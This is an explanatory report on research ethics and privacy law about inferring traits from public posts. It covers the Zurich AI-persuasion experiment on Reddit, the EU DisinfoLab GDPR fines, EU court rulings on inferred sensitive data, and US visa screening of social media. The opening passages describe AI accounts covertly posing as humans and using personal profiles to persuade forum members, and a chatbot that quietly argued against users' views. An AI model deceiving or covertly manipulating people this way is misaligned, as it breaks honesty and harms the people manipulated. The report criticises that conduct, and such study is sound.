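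The university's ethics committee had considered the plan a year earlier and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

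The lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and the university told Swissinfo that the researchers were therefore responsible. It had nevertheless issued a formal warning, and in its reply to the moderators it called the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish and issued a fuller apology.

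Casey Fiesler, co-author of the 2018 survey, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect their opponent is a bot.

A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data, but that they must not manipulate its members. The American rule makes a similar distinction. If it had applied, replying to people would have counted as interaction and made them human subjects, while downloading their last 100 posts would probably have been exempt. But the moderators also objected to the profiling, which they said targeted people in ways they "did not sign up for", and Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about it too.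 A rule that separates observing from interacting would have stopped the researchers from using the profiles in this way, but not from making them.

Two projects from 2026 cast doubt on the claim that such research requires unwitting subjects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information faster. These preregistered experiments answered much of the Zurich team's main question.

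The Zurich researchers could reply that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives that reply some support. The team assigned some of their 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Realistic conditions therefore matter a great deal. But this team created them for study participants with its own chatbot, and did not have to enter a community that had banned AI accounts.

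That design can't reproduce a forum where people believe they are arguing with other humans, so some questions would remain unanswered without deception. Researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept a deceptive study at some unspecified time, and then tell them everything once it ended. r/ChangeMyView would probably have refused, since its moderators say they would have declined the Zurich study.

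Such scandals can also harm researchers who had no part in them. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the experiment and warned that companies use ethical failures as a reason to restrict outside research. It noted that the same companies experiment on their own users, and said it suspected that many were already running similar tests with AI under even less oversight.

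## The EU DisinfoLab fines and European law on inferred traits

In Europe, a researcher who downloads public tweets has legal duties towards the people who wrote them. American law takes almost the opposite approach to public data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and covers information about any identifiable person, even if that person has published it. Less than three months later, EU DisinfoLab, a small Brussels group, sorted thousands of Twitter users into political camps and put the raw data online.

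### A study of the Benalla affair

In July 2018 *Le Monde* identified a man in a video hitting a May Day protester as Alexandre Benalla, an aide to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The scandal filled French Twitter, and a small number of accounts produced much of the traffic. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit organisation that studies disinformation, wanted to know whether these accounts belonged to committed activists or whether disinformation had inflated the numbers. The Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the decision of Belgium's data protection regulator, describes what happened:

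1. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a co-founder of the group who worked on the study as a volunteer, used commercial software to collect tweets about the affair. The study drew on data from about 55,000 accounts.
2. The study sorted more than 3,300 of these accounts into four political classes.
3. The group's managing director asked Vanderbiest to look for overlaps with accounts from his earlier work on the "Macron leaks", a disinformation campaign during the presidential election. The study also drew on his earlier analyses of which users seemed close to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik.
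4. On 5 August Vanderbiest tweeted a link to two spreadsheets of raw data. The group put two more online on 7 August and published the study the next day.

One class grouped conservatives in and around the party Les Républicains with opponents of same-sex marriage. Another centred on the far-right National Rally, a third on the left-wing La France insoumise, and the last on the media and Macron's party. The classes were rough, and the left-wing one was described as containing "a few false positives". Some of the people whose tweets the group analysed had never stated a political affiliation on Twitter.

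The spreadsheets included usernames and profile biographies, some of which mentioned religion or sexual orientation. One file labelled identifiable users as pro-Russian. By October the French regulator, the CNIL, had received 241 complaints and enquiries. The Belgian regulator led the case because the group was based in Belgium, but it had to consult the CNIL before deciding.

### What the regulator accepted

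EU DisinfoLab argued that Twitter users had made the data public themselves. The regulator answered that public information about a person is still personal data, and that anyone who reuses it for a new purpose needs a legal basis. Twitter users do not reasonably expect another organisation to profile their politics. EU DisinfoLab could still profile them without consent if it had another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighed the users' interests.

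The regulator judged the study separately from the publication of the raw files:

| | Carrying out the study | Publishing the raw files |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism exemption | Granted, so the group did not have to inform people beforehand | Refused |
| Research exemption | Refused | Refused |
| Main faults | No risk assessment, poor security | No legal basis, no notice to users, names and biographies left in |

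The journalism exemption did not require a press card. The EU's top court had already applied it to a Latvian man who filmed police officers in their station and posted the video online. The Belgian law in force in summer 2018 did not require journalists to follow a code of ethics either, although a later law did. The regulator accepted that warning people in advance could have compromised the study, so it excused the group from telling them.

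The regulator refused the research exemption, which has stricter conditions. Researchers don't have to inform each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must protect people in other ways. The regulator expected at least internal records, a risk assessment and a public privacy policy explaining how the group handled the data. The group had none of these. It cited five press interviews given in the week before publication, but the regulator did not consider them a substitute.

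The regulator reasoned that journalists can cite a software tool without explaining how it handles data, whereas scientists must be open about their methods. EU DisinfoLab therefore had more freedom as a journalist than it would have had as a scientist. The distinction makes some sense, but it also gives an organisation a reason to call its research journalism.

Neither exemption excused EU DisinfoLab from assessing the risks first or keeping the data secure. The regulator held that inferring people's political views from tweets created sensitive data, even if the tweets were public, so a volunteer's study for a small charity counted as high-risk.

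The breach of the rules on sensitive data found in the decision concerned the biographies in the published files. The decision did not rule that classifying people by their politics without consent was illegal in itself. It also left open what allowed the group to create 3,300 political labels, since the journalism exemption it granted covered only the duty to inform people.

### Why publishing the files was illegal

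Critics had attacked Vanderbiest's early results and demanded to see his sources. EU DisinfoLab claimed a legitimate interest in publishing them, which meant passing three tests:

- Purpose: the aim must be legitimate. The regulator accepted that the group wanted to open a debate about its sources and defend its reputation.
- Necessity: there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim. The group failed this test because it could have replaced names with codes, removed the biographies and restricted access. The study itself had promised the raw data only to interested researchers and accredited journalists.
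- Balance: the interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people concerned. The group failed this test too, because the labels could damage people's private lives and careers.

On the last test, the group cited Twitter's terms, which made clear that posts were public, and its privacy policy, which mentioned research. The regulator replied that the terms could not lead users to expect to be put in categories such as "Russophile". It accepted that people who declare a political allegiance can expect others to discuss it. But someone who mentions their sexual orientation in a biography does not expect it to circulate in a file about a political scandal. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would lead to the same result.

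The group also argued that Twitter usernames were already pseudonyms. But some were people's full names, and the group had not checked how easily the people behind the other usernames could be identified. That check matters more now that an AI agent can often find the person behind a username.

Even journalists must weigh each person's prominence and past conduct against the public interest in naming them. The group could not have done this for so many people in the few days before it published. It reasonably wanted others to be able to check its work, since outsiders cannot judge a classification without seeing how it treats particular accounts. Controlled access would have met most of that need without exposing anyone publicly.

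### Why the fines were so small

The Belgian regulator's draft of September 2021 proposed only a warning and a reprimand. The CNIL objected that the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the seriousness of the breaches justified a fine. In January 2022 the Belgian regulator fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200, and reprimanded both.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. These two fines came to about seven cents for each of the 55,000 accounts. The regulator gave several reasons for leniency:

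- The group was a small non-profit organisation, and Vanderbiest was a private individual.
- The GDPR was only two months old, and Belgium had not yet written its journalism and research exemptions into national law.
- Both had apologised publicly. The group had a bailiff oversee the destruction of the data in September 2018, and it hired a data protection officer the next month.
- Someone at Vanderbiest's university had suggested that he publish the raw data.
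- Opponents were attacking the researchers personally online, which may have affected their judgement.

However, the breaches concerned basic principles of the law, and more than 240 people had complained. The group had also sent inspectors undated compliance documents, and later admitted that the documents did not exist at the time of the study. It said its lawyers had recommended this strategy.

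The regulator acknowledged that the fines did not fully reflect the risk to the people in the files. It also named EU DisinfoLab and Vanderbiest in the published decision, against their wishes, so that complainants could use the decision to respond to the labels attached to them. Being named may have hurt the charity more than its fine did, because it depends on its reputation. The fines and the naming did not recover the data, and the files were still circulating online in 2022.

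### Rules for sensitive traits

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, which means data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Pregnancy counts as health data. Age, income, interests and home address are not on the list.

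An organisation may use special category data only if one of ten exceptions applies. These include explicit consent and scientific research that national or EU law permits with suitable safeguards. The organisation also needs an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest. EU DisinfoLab had no legal basis for publishing the files, so publication would have been unlawful even if an exception had applied.

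Another exception covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". That person must have published the fact themselves, so a friend's tweet about a baby shower does not bring the pregnancy under the exception. The exception was more likely to cover the biographies in the Benalla files, since users had written them for public profiles. The Autorité de protection des données did not examine that point closely and said only that the group had not shown that any exception applied. The exception could not have covered the political labels, because the group had created them.

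Organisations must also inform people when they obtain data about them from someone else or from a public source. The Belgian regulator treated tweets that the group's software had collected as data from such a source. Organisations normally have at most a month to explain who they are, what kind of data they hold, where it came from and what they want it for. Without this information, people do not know that an inference exists, so they cannot object to it or correct it.

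These rules do not apply to purely personal activities. The GDPR therefore does not cover a friend who reads the woman's posts and privately guesses that she is pregnant, but it does cover a company that sells the same guess.

### Three rulings on inference

The Belgian regulator treated inferred political opinions as sensitive in January 2022, when it was still unclear whether Article 9 covered inferred traits. The EU's Court of Justice has since mostly answered that question in three rulings.

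**OT** (C-184/20, August 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation, whom the court called OT, to declare his private interests. An ethics commission would then publish much of the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. OT refused to make the declaration, partly to protect his own privacy and that of the people he would have to name.

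Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that publishing data that can reveal someone's orientation through comparison or deduction counts as processing special category data. It reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of giving such data extra protection. It also held that fighting corruption did not justify publishing so much about people's partners and relatives online.

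**Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21, July 2023).** Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook to stop linking users' accounts to data about their activity on other websites and apps without their consent. Facebook collected this data through tools such as embedded Like buttons. Some of the sites covered subjects such as dating, party politics or health.

The court held that such data falls under Article 9 if it can reveal a sensitive trait, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies.

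The court also interpreted "manifestly made public" narrowly. Visiting a website does not meet the test, and clicking a Like or Share button meets it only if the user has clearly chosen, knowing the consequences, to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. A default setting would not normally be enough, so the Likes in Kosinski's study would probably not qualify today.

In Schrems v Meta (C-446/21, October 2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had received Facebook ads aimed at gay people, although his profile did not mention his orientation. Meta based these ads on an analysis of his interests. It had also shown him an ad for an Austrian politician because he had things in common with users who liked that politician. In 2019 he mentioned his orientation while criticising Facebook's use of data at a live-streamed public panel discussion.

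The court left it to Austrian judges to decide whether he had manifestly made his orientation public. Even if he had, Meta could not use that remark to justify collecting and analysing other data about his orientation to target ads at him. The court separately held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains for advertising without any limit on time or type of data.

This ruling protects people who are open about a trait in one setting. For example, a man who comes out in a speech does not allow a company to study his browsing for evidence of whom he dates. The Belgian regulator had reasoned similarly about the biographies.

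### Advertising and biometric data

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to all but the smallest online platforms since February 2024, prohibits platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike the GDPR's ban on processing such data, this ban applies even if the user consents. If the OT ruling applies here too, platforms are prohibited from targeting people by an inferred religion or illness as well as a stated one.

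In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by the LinkedIn groups they had joined. Civil society organisations had complained that joining a group could reveal a person's politics, religion or sexual orientation, and the European Commission had asked the company for information. The EU's ban on targeting by such traits covers only ads, so a platform may still infer a trait to recommend posts if it complies with the GDPR.

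In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the Commission for unlawfully using sensitive data about people's political views to target ads on X. The Commission ran the ads in 2023 to promote a proposed law against child abuse material, and excluded Dutch users who appeared interested in terms such as "Brexit", "Marine Le Pen" and "Christian". Participants in Wei's study had generally found this kind of interest targeting fair.

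The EU's AI Act goes further, but for biometric data, such as facial features. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use this data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully obtained datasets and for some police work.

The Act's ban does not cover text, follows or Likes. A company may not use software that judges a man's orientation from the shape of his face in his profile photo, but the ban does not stop it from running his tweets through a language model, though the GDPR still applies. Treating faces differently is partly justified, because people cannot easily change them and many researchers doubt that they show such traits at all. But text is probably better evidence of these traits, so the ban leaves out what is likely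 the more reliable method.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to simplify the AI Act. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes keep the law's main provisions.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. A draft leaked in autumn 2025 would have overturned much of the OT ruling. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the draft limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, criticised the draft for weakening the protection of health data, political views and other sensitive information, and for giving AI companies a "blank check" to use Europeans' data.

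The Commission dropped the narrower definition of sensitive data before publishing the final proposal on 19 November 2025, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The proposal kept other contested changes, including a new definition of personal data and an exception for sensitive data that incidentally ends up in AI training.

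Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the exception and favours looser rules for AI development. A developer who collects millions of posts will inevitably include some about illness or religion, without wanting to know anything about the people who wrote them.

In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the scope of the proposed exception to be clarified, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The slides describe it as covering both developing and operating AI systems. Training a model on a post about depression is very different from using the finished model to identify depressed users, and a loosely worded exception might allow both. In comments that the Council of the EU collected from member states in March, Latvia objected to writing special rules for a single technology.

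The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has made its own changes. An early compromise text removed the new definition of personal data, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. On 21 October, the Council announced an agreed negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and would make AI training easier. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, promised "high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, saw the position as weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training.

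The European Parliament has not agreed on a position. noyb's *Ranking* reports that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that by early December 2026 negotiations in Parliament had paused because of a split in the largest political group, the centre-right EPP. The existing definition of special category data therefore remains in force, together with the court's broad reading of it. The narrower version could return only if the institutions restore it during the negotiations.

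### How far the protection should reach

The main objection to the court's reading is that almost any data can reveal something sensitive. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, a photo may show a wheelchair or a headscarf, and location data may place someone at a mosque on a Friday afternoon. In principle, almost every organisation that handles people's names or photos would then have to rely on one of the ten exceptions.

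The court's rule on mixed data makes this problem worse for anyone who collects posts. Suppose that one public post in 1,000 reveals a sensitive fact about someone, and that posts are independent. The probability that a corpus of n posts contains no such post is then 0.999ⁿ. For 5,000 posts, a small corpus in Twitter research, that is less than 1%. A linguist who studies how people abbreviate words would therefore almost certainly hold special category data without seeking it.

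A rule that nearly everyone breaks also gives regulators a lot of discretion over whom to pursue. They might choose a small charity whose critics complain loudly and overlook a little-known data broker.

But the leaked draft focused on traits that data reveals directly, which people have often chosen to disclose. It would have removed much of the protection for traits that people kept to themselves but a program inferred, where they need protection most. For example, the Likes for singers and television series in Kosinski's study do not reveal such traits directly.

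| Information about a person | Court's current reading | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| A biography that says "gay" | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| The name of a man's husband | Sensitive | Uncertain |
| Likes that a model uses to infer orientation | Sensitive | Probably not |
| A home address found from geotags | Not usually sensitive | Not sensitive |

The draft would arguably have preserved some protection. Its supporters could say that a label such as "probably gay" in a company's database reveals the trait directly and so would still count as sensitive. But a company could avoid the label by giving an audience a number instead of a name, or by letting a model choose whom to show an ad without recording why. It would still be treating people differently because of their orientation.

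A middle course would consider an organisation's purpose. In their 2020 guidelines on targeting social media users, the EU's data protection authorities said that information about a single visit to a place of worship would not usually count as sensitive data, but could if an organisation combined it with other data or used it to infer religion. Under this test, the linguist could study abbreviations freely, while EU DisinfoLab would be handling sensitive data once it began assigning political labels.

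A company's purposes are hard to prove and can change. It can collect data for one reason and search it for sensitive traits years later. The court probably had this risk in mind when it held in the Bundeskartellamt case that a company's intentions do not matter.

It is also unclear how accurate a guess must be to "reveal" anything. On the same day as the Schrems ruling, the court held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. It has not said how low that probability can go. A flag that is right 32% of the time, as in the earlier example based on Kosinski's study, hardly reveals a man's sexual orientation in the ordinary sense, but it could still harm him.

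It would make more sense to keep the broad definition and improve the exceptions. The linguist needs a clear exception for researchers who draw no conclusions about individuals, delete names early and keep the posts secure. That exception would not cover anyone who labels 3,300 people by their politics, however subtle the evidence.

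## Government screening of posts and American law on public data

The Belgian regulator treated political views inferred from tweets as sensitive data. In the United States, immigration officials read posts to judge people's political views and have revoked visas over what they found. They have also told many visa applicants to make their accounts public before officials review them.

### Opening private accounts

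Since 2019, most applicants for an American visa have had to list the social media accounts they had used in the previous five years. On 18 June 2025, the State Department announced that it would instruct applicants for student and exchange visas to set all their profiles to "public". In December 2025, it extended the instruction to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas and to their families.

Three labour unions are suing over the screening. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, they allege that people who already live in the country must also make their profiles public when they reapply for a visa, and that officials count a refusal against them.

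The instruction undermines the "already public" defence, because someone who makes an account public to get a visa hasn't chosen a wider audience. The hypothetical woman who told only her approved followers that she was pregnant would have to make those posts public or delete them before applying to study in Chicago. If she kept them, her employer, a stalker or her own government could read them as well as the consulate.

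Official descriptions of what screeners look for are broad. An executive order of 20 January 2025 said foreigners in the United States should not hold "hostile attitudes" towards the government or support foreign terrorists. That April, the agency that decides on green cards announced it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants, and in August it added anti-American views.

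### From a website to the State Department

The best account of how the screening worked comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026). The judge relied on facts that the government and the people suing it had both accepted. Many came from an earlier trial, *AAUP v. Rubio*, which the American Association of University Professors and others had brought. In the cases of campus protesters, the process had five steps:

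1. In spring 2025 an intelligence team at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) received more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests related to Israel, including American citizens. At least 75% of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles students and professors it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.
2. Analysts searched public sources for, among other things, statements in support of Hamas.
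3. They wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people.
4. ICE's parent department referred between 10 and 50 of them to the State Department.
5. Officials there made recommendations. Only the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, could declare someone deportable on foreign policy grounds.

At most about 1% of the names reached the State Department, which the government can cite as evidence of restraint. But the judge in the earlier trial found that officials approved action against almost everyone whose name investigators forwarded. The two sides in the later case agreed that 25–30% of referrals of visa holders led to no action, though that figure may include other kinds of referral.

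The head of the intelligence office testified that nobody had told him what "supporting terrorist organizations" meant. John Armstrong, the State Department's senior consular official, thought a call to limit military aid to Israel could count, and that calling Israel an apartheid state might too. Analysts and officials were therefore inferring support for terrorism from political opinions without an agreed definition of such support. Nobody could measure the precision of such a system, because there are no correct answers to check its results against.

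### Who lost a visa

Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate student with a green card, had helped lead protests against Israel's war in Gaza. ICE's report on him, dated 6 March 2025, noted no criminal history and attached news articles, social media posts and a Canary Mission page. Two days later Rubio declared him deportable, and agents arrested him that evening. Armstrong had written that he knew of no earlier use of this power. The White House said Khalil had handed out Hamas fliers, but according to the letter referring his case, he had been involved in a protest where people distributed them. A court ordered his release in June 2025, but the government was still trying to deport him in August 2026.

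Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, lost her student visa after co-writing a student newspaper article that criticised the university for rejecting resolutions on Gaza and divestment from Israeli companies. In its report on her, ICE also attached a news story about a pro-Palestinian student group suspended over its signs, but the analysts could not find pictures of the signs. The referral letter contained no claim that she was directly connected with the group.

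In these two cases officials inferred a dangerous allegiance from protests, writing and association. After the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, officials acted on views that people had stated openly. The deputy secretary of state asked X users to send him comments by foreigners who praised or made light of the killing. In October the State Department published six examples of people whose visas it had revoked, including a German who had written "when fascists die, democrats don't complain". A rule against inference would not have protected the people who wrote these comments.

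It is unclear how many people have lost visas over speech. Rubio said in March 2025 that the total might exceed 300, and the White House adviser Stephen Miller spoke that November of tens of thousands of revocations. Miller's figure does not separate revocations over posts from those over crimes or expired stays.

### The security argument

Rubio argues that a visa is permission to visit, not a right, and that officials should be able to revoke one if they learn of views that would have led them to refuse it. He also says that supporters of Hamas threaten national security and that the protests made campuses hostile to Jewish students.

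The argument has some force, because governments have wide freedom to choose which foreigners to admit, and a post can reveal a threat that nobody would disclose on a form. Armstrong also testified that the State Department had no policy of revoking visas for constitutionally protected speech. An ICE assistant director said that in more than 20 years he had never heard of such a policy.

But officials acknowledged that none of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for a terrorist group. These cases show that screening can find critics of Israel. They are not evidence that it can find dangerous people, though it may have found some whose cases are secret. Someone planning an attack has more reason than an ordinary student to delete posts or leave an account off the form.

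### Software and facial recognition

Less is certain about the software. According to the agreed facts about the protesters, analysts worked through names, and one determined person could have done much the same with a search engine. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites March 2025 press reports of an "AI-fueled Catch and Revoke" programme that reviewed student visa holders' accounts.

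Techdirt's *Clearview stories* summarises a leaked document, obtained by 404 Media, about the tools available to ICE officials. These include location data from smartphones, facial recognition apps, and software that lets officials stay anonymous online or approach people undercover. The document does not show how often ICE uses these tools on visa holders.

The main claims about screening rest on very different evidence:

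| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ICE investigated protesters using names taken mostly from Canary Mission | Testimony that both sides accept |
| The State Department revoked visas over posts about Kirk | Its own announcements |
| ICE has a wide range of tracking tools | A leaked document |
| AI reviews student visa holders' accounts | Press reports |
| The government monitors foreigners' posts on a mass scale for views it dislikes | Allegation in the unions' lawsuit |
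| Refusing to open a profile counts against people who reapply | Allegation in the unions' lawsuit |

ICE is also a customer of Clearview, whose software compares a photograph with images collected from the public internet. Clearview has been testing a tool called InquiryIQ that expands a face match into addresses, employers and accounts. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the tool could also research the person's associates. A photograph of a stranger at a protest could then lead to her posts and friends, even if she had never used her real name online.

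Lacsina reported in September 2026 that Clearview told reporters it had not released InquiryIQ to the police and that a human would have to verify the results. The company also argues that automated searches could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something. This would be an advantage over the protest investigations, in which officials relied on an anonymous website's profiles.

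Errors accumulate, however, when one search depends on another. If a tool matched faces correctly 95% of the time, then found the right social media account for 90% of the people it had matched correctly, about 86% of searches would end at the right person's account. In the other 14%, an official might read a stranger's opinions and attribute them to the person in the photograph.

### People who stopped posting

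Some of the best evidence of self-censorship comes from the Stanford case. One plaintiff, a foreign former student called Jane Doe in court papers, had written online in support of Palestinians, and Canary Mission had published a profile of her. After reading about the arrests, she deleted a social media account and stopped going to protests. The only public sign of her views she still allows herself is a pair of watermelon earrings, which have the colours of the Palestinian flag and are easy to take off.

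The other plaintiff was Stanford University's student newspaper. Foreign students on its staff resigned, turned down assignments or asked the paper to remove old articles, and foreign sources refused to speak on the record. The plaintiffs swore to these facts and the government accepted them for the trial. They show that some people went silent because they feared losing their immigration status, but not how common this was.

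The unions tried to measure it with a survey of their members. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reproduces the results from an announcement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions:

| Respondents who knew about the surveillance | Changed their social media activity |
|---|---|
| United Auto Workers (UAW), all | Over 60% |
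| United Auto Workers, not US citizens | Over 80% |
| Communications Workers of America (CWA), all | Over 30% |
| Communications Workers of America, not US citizens | Over 40% |

According to EFF, respondents most often mentioned posts that criticised the Trump administration or its policies. Many also avoided rallies or being publicly identified with their union, and one did not report a wage theft claim.

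The percentages leave out people who had not heard of the surveillance. If 500 of 1,000 respondents had known about it and 300 of those had changed what they posted, the unions could report 60%, although only 30% of all respondents had changed anything. Members who were frightened or angry may also have been more likely to answer. The higher figures for noncitizens are more persuasive, since one would expect them if fear of deportation were the cause.

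Comparing what foreigners and citizens posted before and after March 2025 would provide better evidence. But researchers would have to collect people's posts and find out or infer their immigration status, and that dataset would be dangerous to the people in it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The professors won their case in September 2025. The court found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had intended to frighten foreign critics of Israel into silence. On 22 January 2026 the judge declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* describes this as an order to stop deporting the groups' members over their advocacy. The judge also gave members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status,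 but an appeals court suspended that remedy. The appeal was still pending in August, when supporters filed the ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio Amicus Brief* (2026).

Jane Doe and the Stanford newspaper won on 28 August 2026. The government had conceded that the two legal provisions it relied on, one for deportation and one for revoking visas, restrict speech based on viewpoint when officials apply them to protected speech. The judge held that applying them this way violates the First Amendment, and that both provisions are too vague for people to know what they may safely say.

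A judge declared it unconstitutional to deport students for criticizing Israel but could not issue an order blocking such deportations, because Congress has reserved that power to the Supreme Court for this part of immigration law. The headline of PBS's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026) therefore overstates the remedy.

Both rulings concern what the government does to people after reading their posts. The unions' case also challenges the monitoring itself. The U.S. government (2026) argued that the order the unions wanted would interfere with immigration law, and that the unions had not shown they had the right to sue. On 1 October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, which EFF (2026) announced as a victory. He decided only that the case could proceed, and by mid-November the docket showed no ruling on whether the monitoring is lawful.

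### State privacy laws

People have even less protection when a company profiles them from their public posts. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. About 20 states have passed their own, but these generally exempt "publicly available information". In Virginia's law, this includes anything that a company reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public, unless she restricted it to a specific audience. A student who made her account public to apply for a visa has removed that restriction. India's 2023 data protection act similarly exempts personal data that people publish themselves, and gives the example of a blogger who posts her views on social media.

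The exemption clearly covers the posts, but it is less clear whether it covers what a company infers from them. A court might find that the hypothetical woman's pregnancy, which she never published, is not publicly available information.

California's privacy law explicitly counts as personal information the inferences a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or intelligence. People can ask a company to show them these inferences. But the law covers inferences drawn from the types of personal information it lists, and its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information. A company could therefore argue that a guess based only on public tweets falls outside the law.

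California's attorney general rejected a similar argument in a 2022 opinion, concluding that a company must disclose an inference even if the inference drew on public records that the company would not have to disclose. That reading makes sense, since the inference is often the only part the person doesn't already know. However, the opinion does not bind courts, and the exemption then covered only government records. Since January 2023 the exemption has also covered information that people make public themselves, so the opinion does not settle whether companies must disclose inferences drawn from tweets.

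Even under the attorney general's reading, the law gives limited protection. The woman would first have to know which company to ask. She could have the company delete only the data it collected from her, which may not include its guesses about her. The law also applies to businesses, not to ICE.

### Free speech as a defence for profiling

The First Amendment protected Jane Doe from punishment for her posts, but it can also protect companies that analyse posts. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. A data broker can argue that a ban on drawing conclusions from public posts would restrict its speech in the same way.

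This is a serious argument, because reporters and historians also infer things that people did not say. A law against inferring illness from public statements could stop a journalist from reporting that a president was hiding an illness. But a broker who sells an employer a list of women who are probably pregnant contributes nothing to public debate. Legislators could more safely restrict particular uses of inferences, such as in hiring or insurance, than ban inference itself.

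Clearview used the free speech defence when the American Civil Liberties Union sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data. In 2021 a judge refused to dismiss the case, and the next year Clearview settled and agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide. The settlement left the constitutional argument unresolved. The Illinois law covers only biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, so it would not help someone whom a company had profiled from her tweets.

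### Aggregation as a search

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. Reading what someone has made public does not normally count as a search. Some judges have accepted an exception, often called the mosaic theory, under which individually lawful observations become a search when the government collects enough of them.

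In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Although anyone could have seen the car on a given day, hardly anyone could have seen all its journeys. If a stranger had a 90% chance of seeing the car each day, independent of the other days, the chance of seeing it on all 28 would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%, and for any real stranger it would be practically zero.

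The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car. It came closer to the mosaic theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. The court held, five to four, that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search because they reveal so much about a person's life.

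A similar argument can be made when the government uses software to analyse ten years of someone's posts, but it is weaker because people choose to post, whereas a phone records its location automatically. The calculation about the car also fails, since a platform may show all of someone's posts on one page, where any stranger can read them. The argument is more convincing when the government has told people to make their private accounts public.

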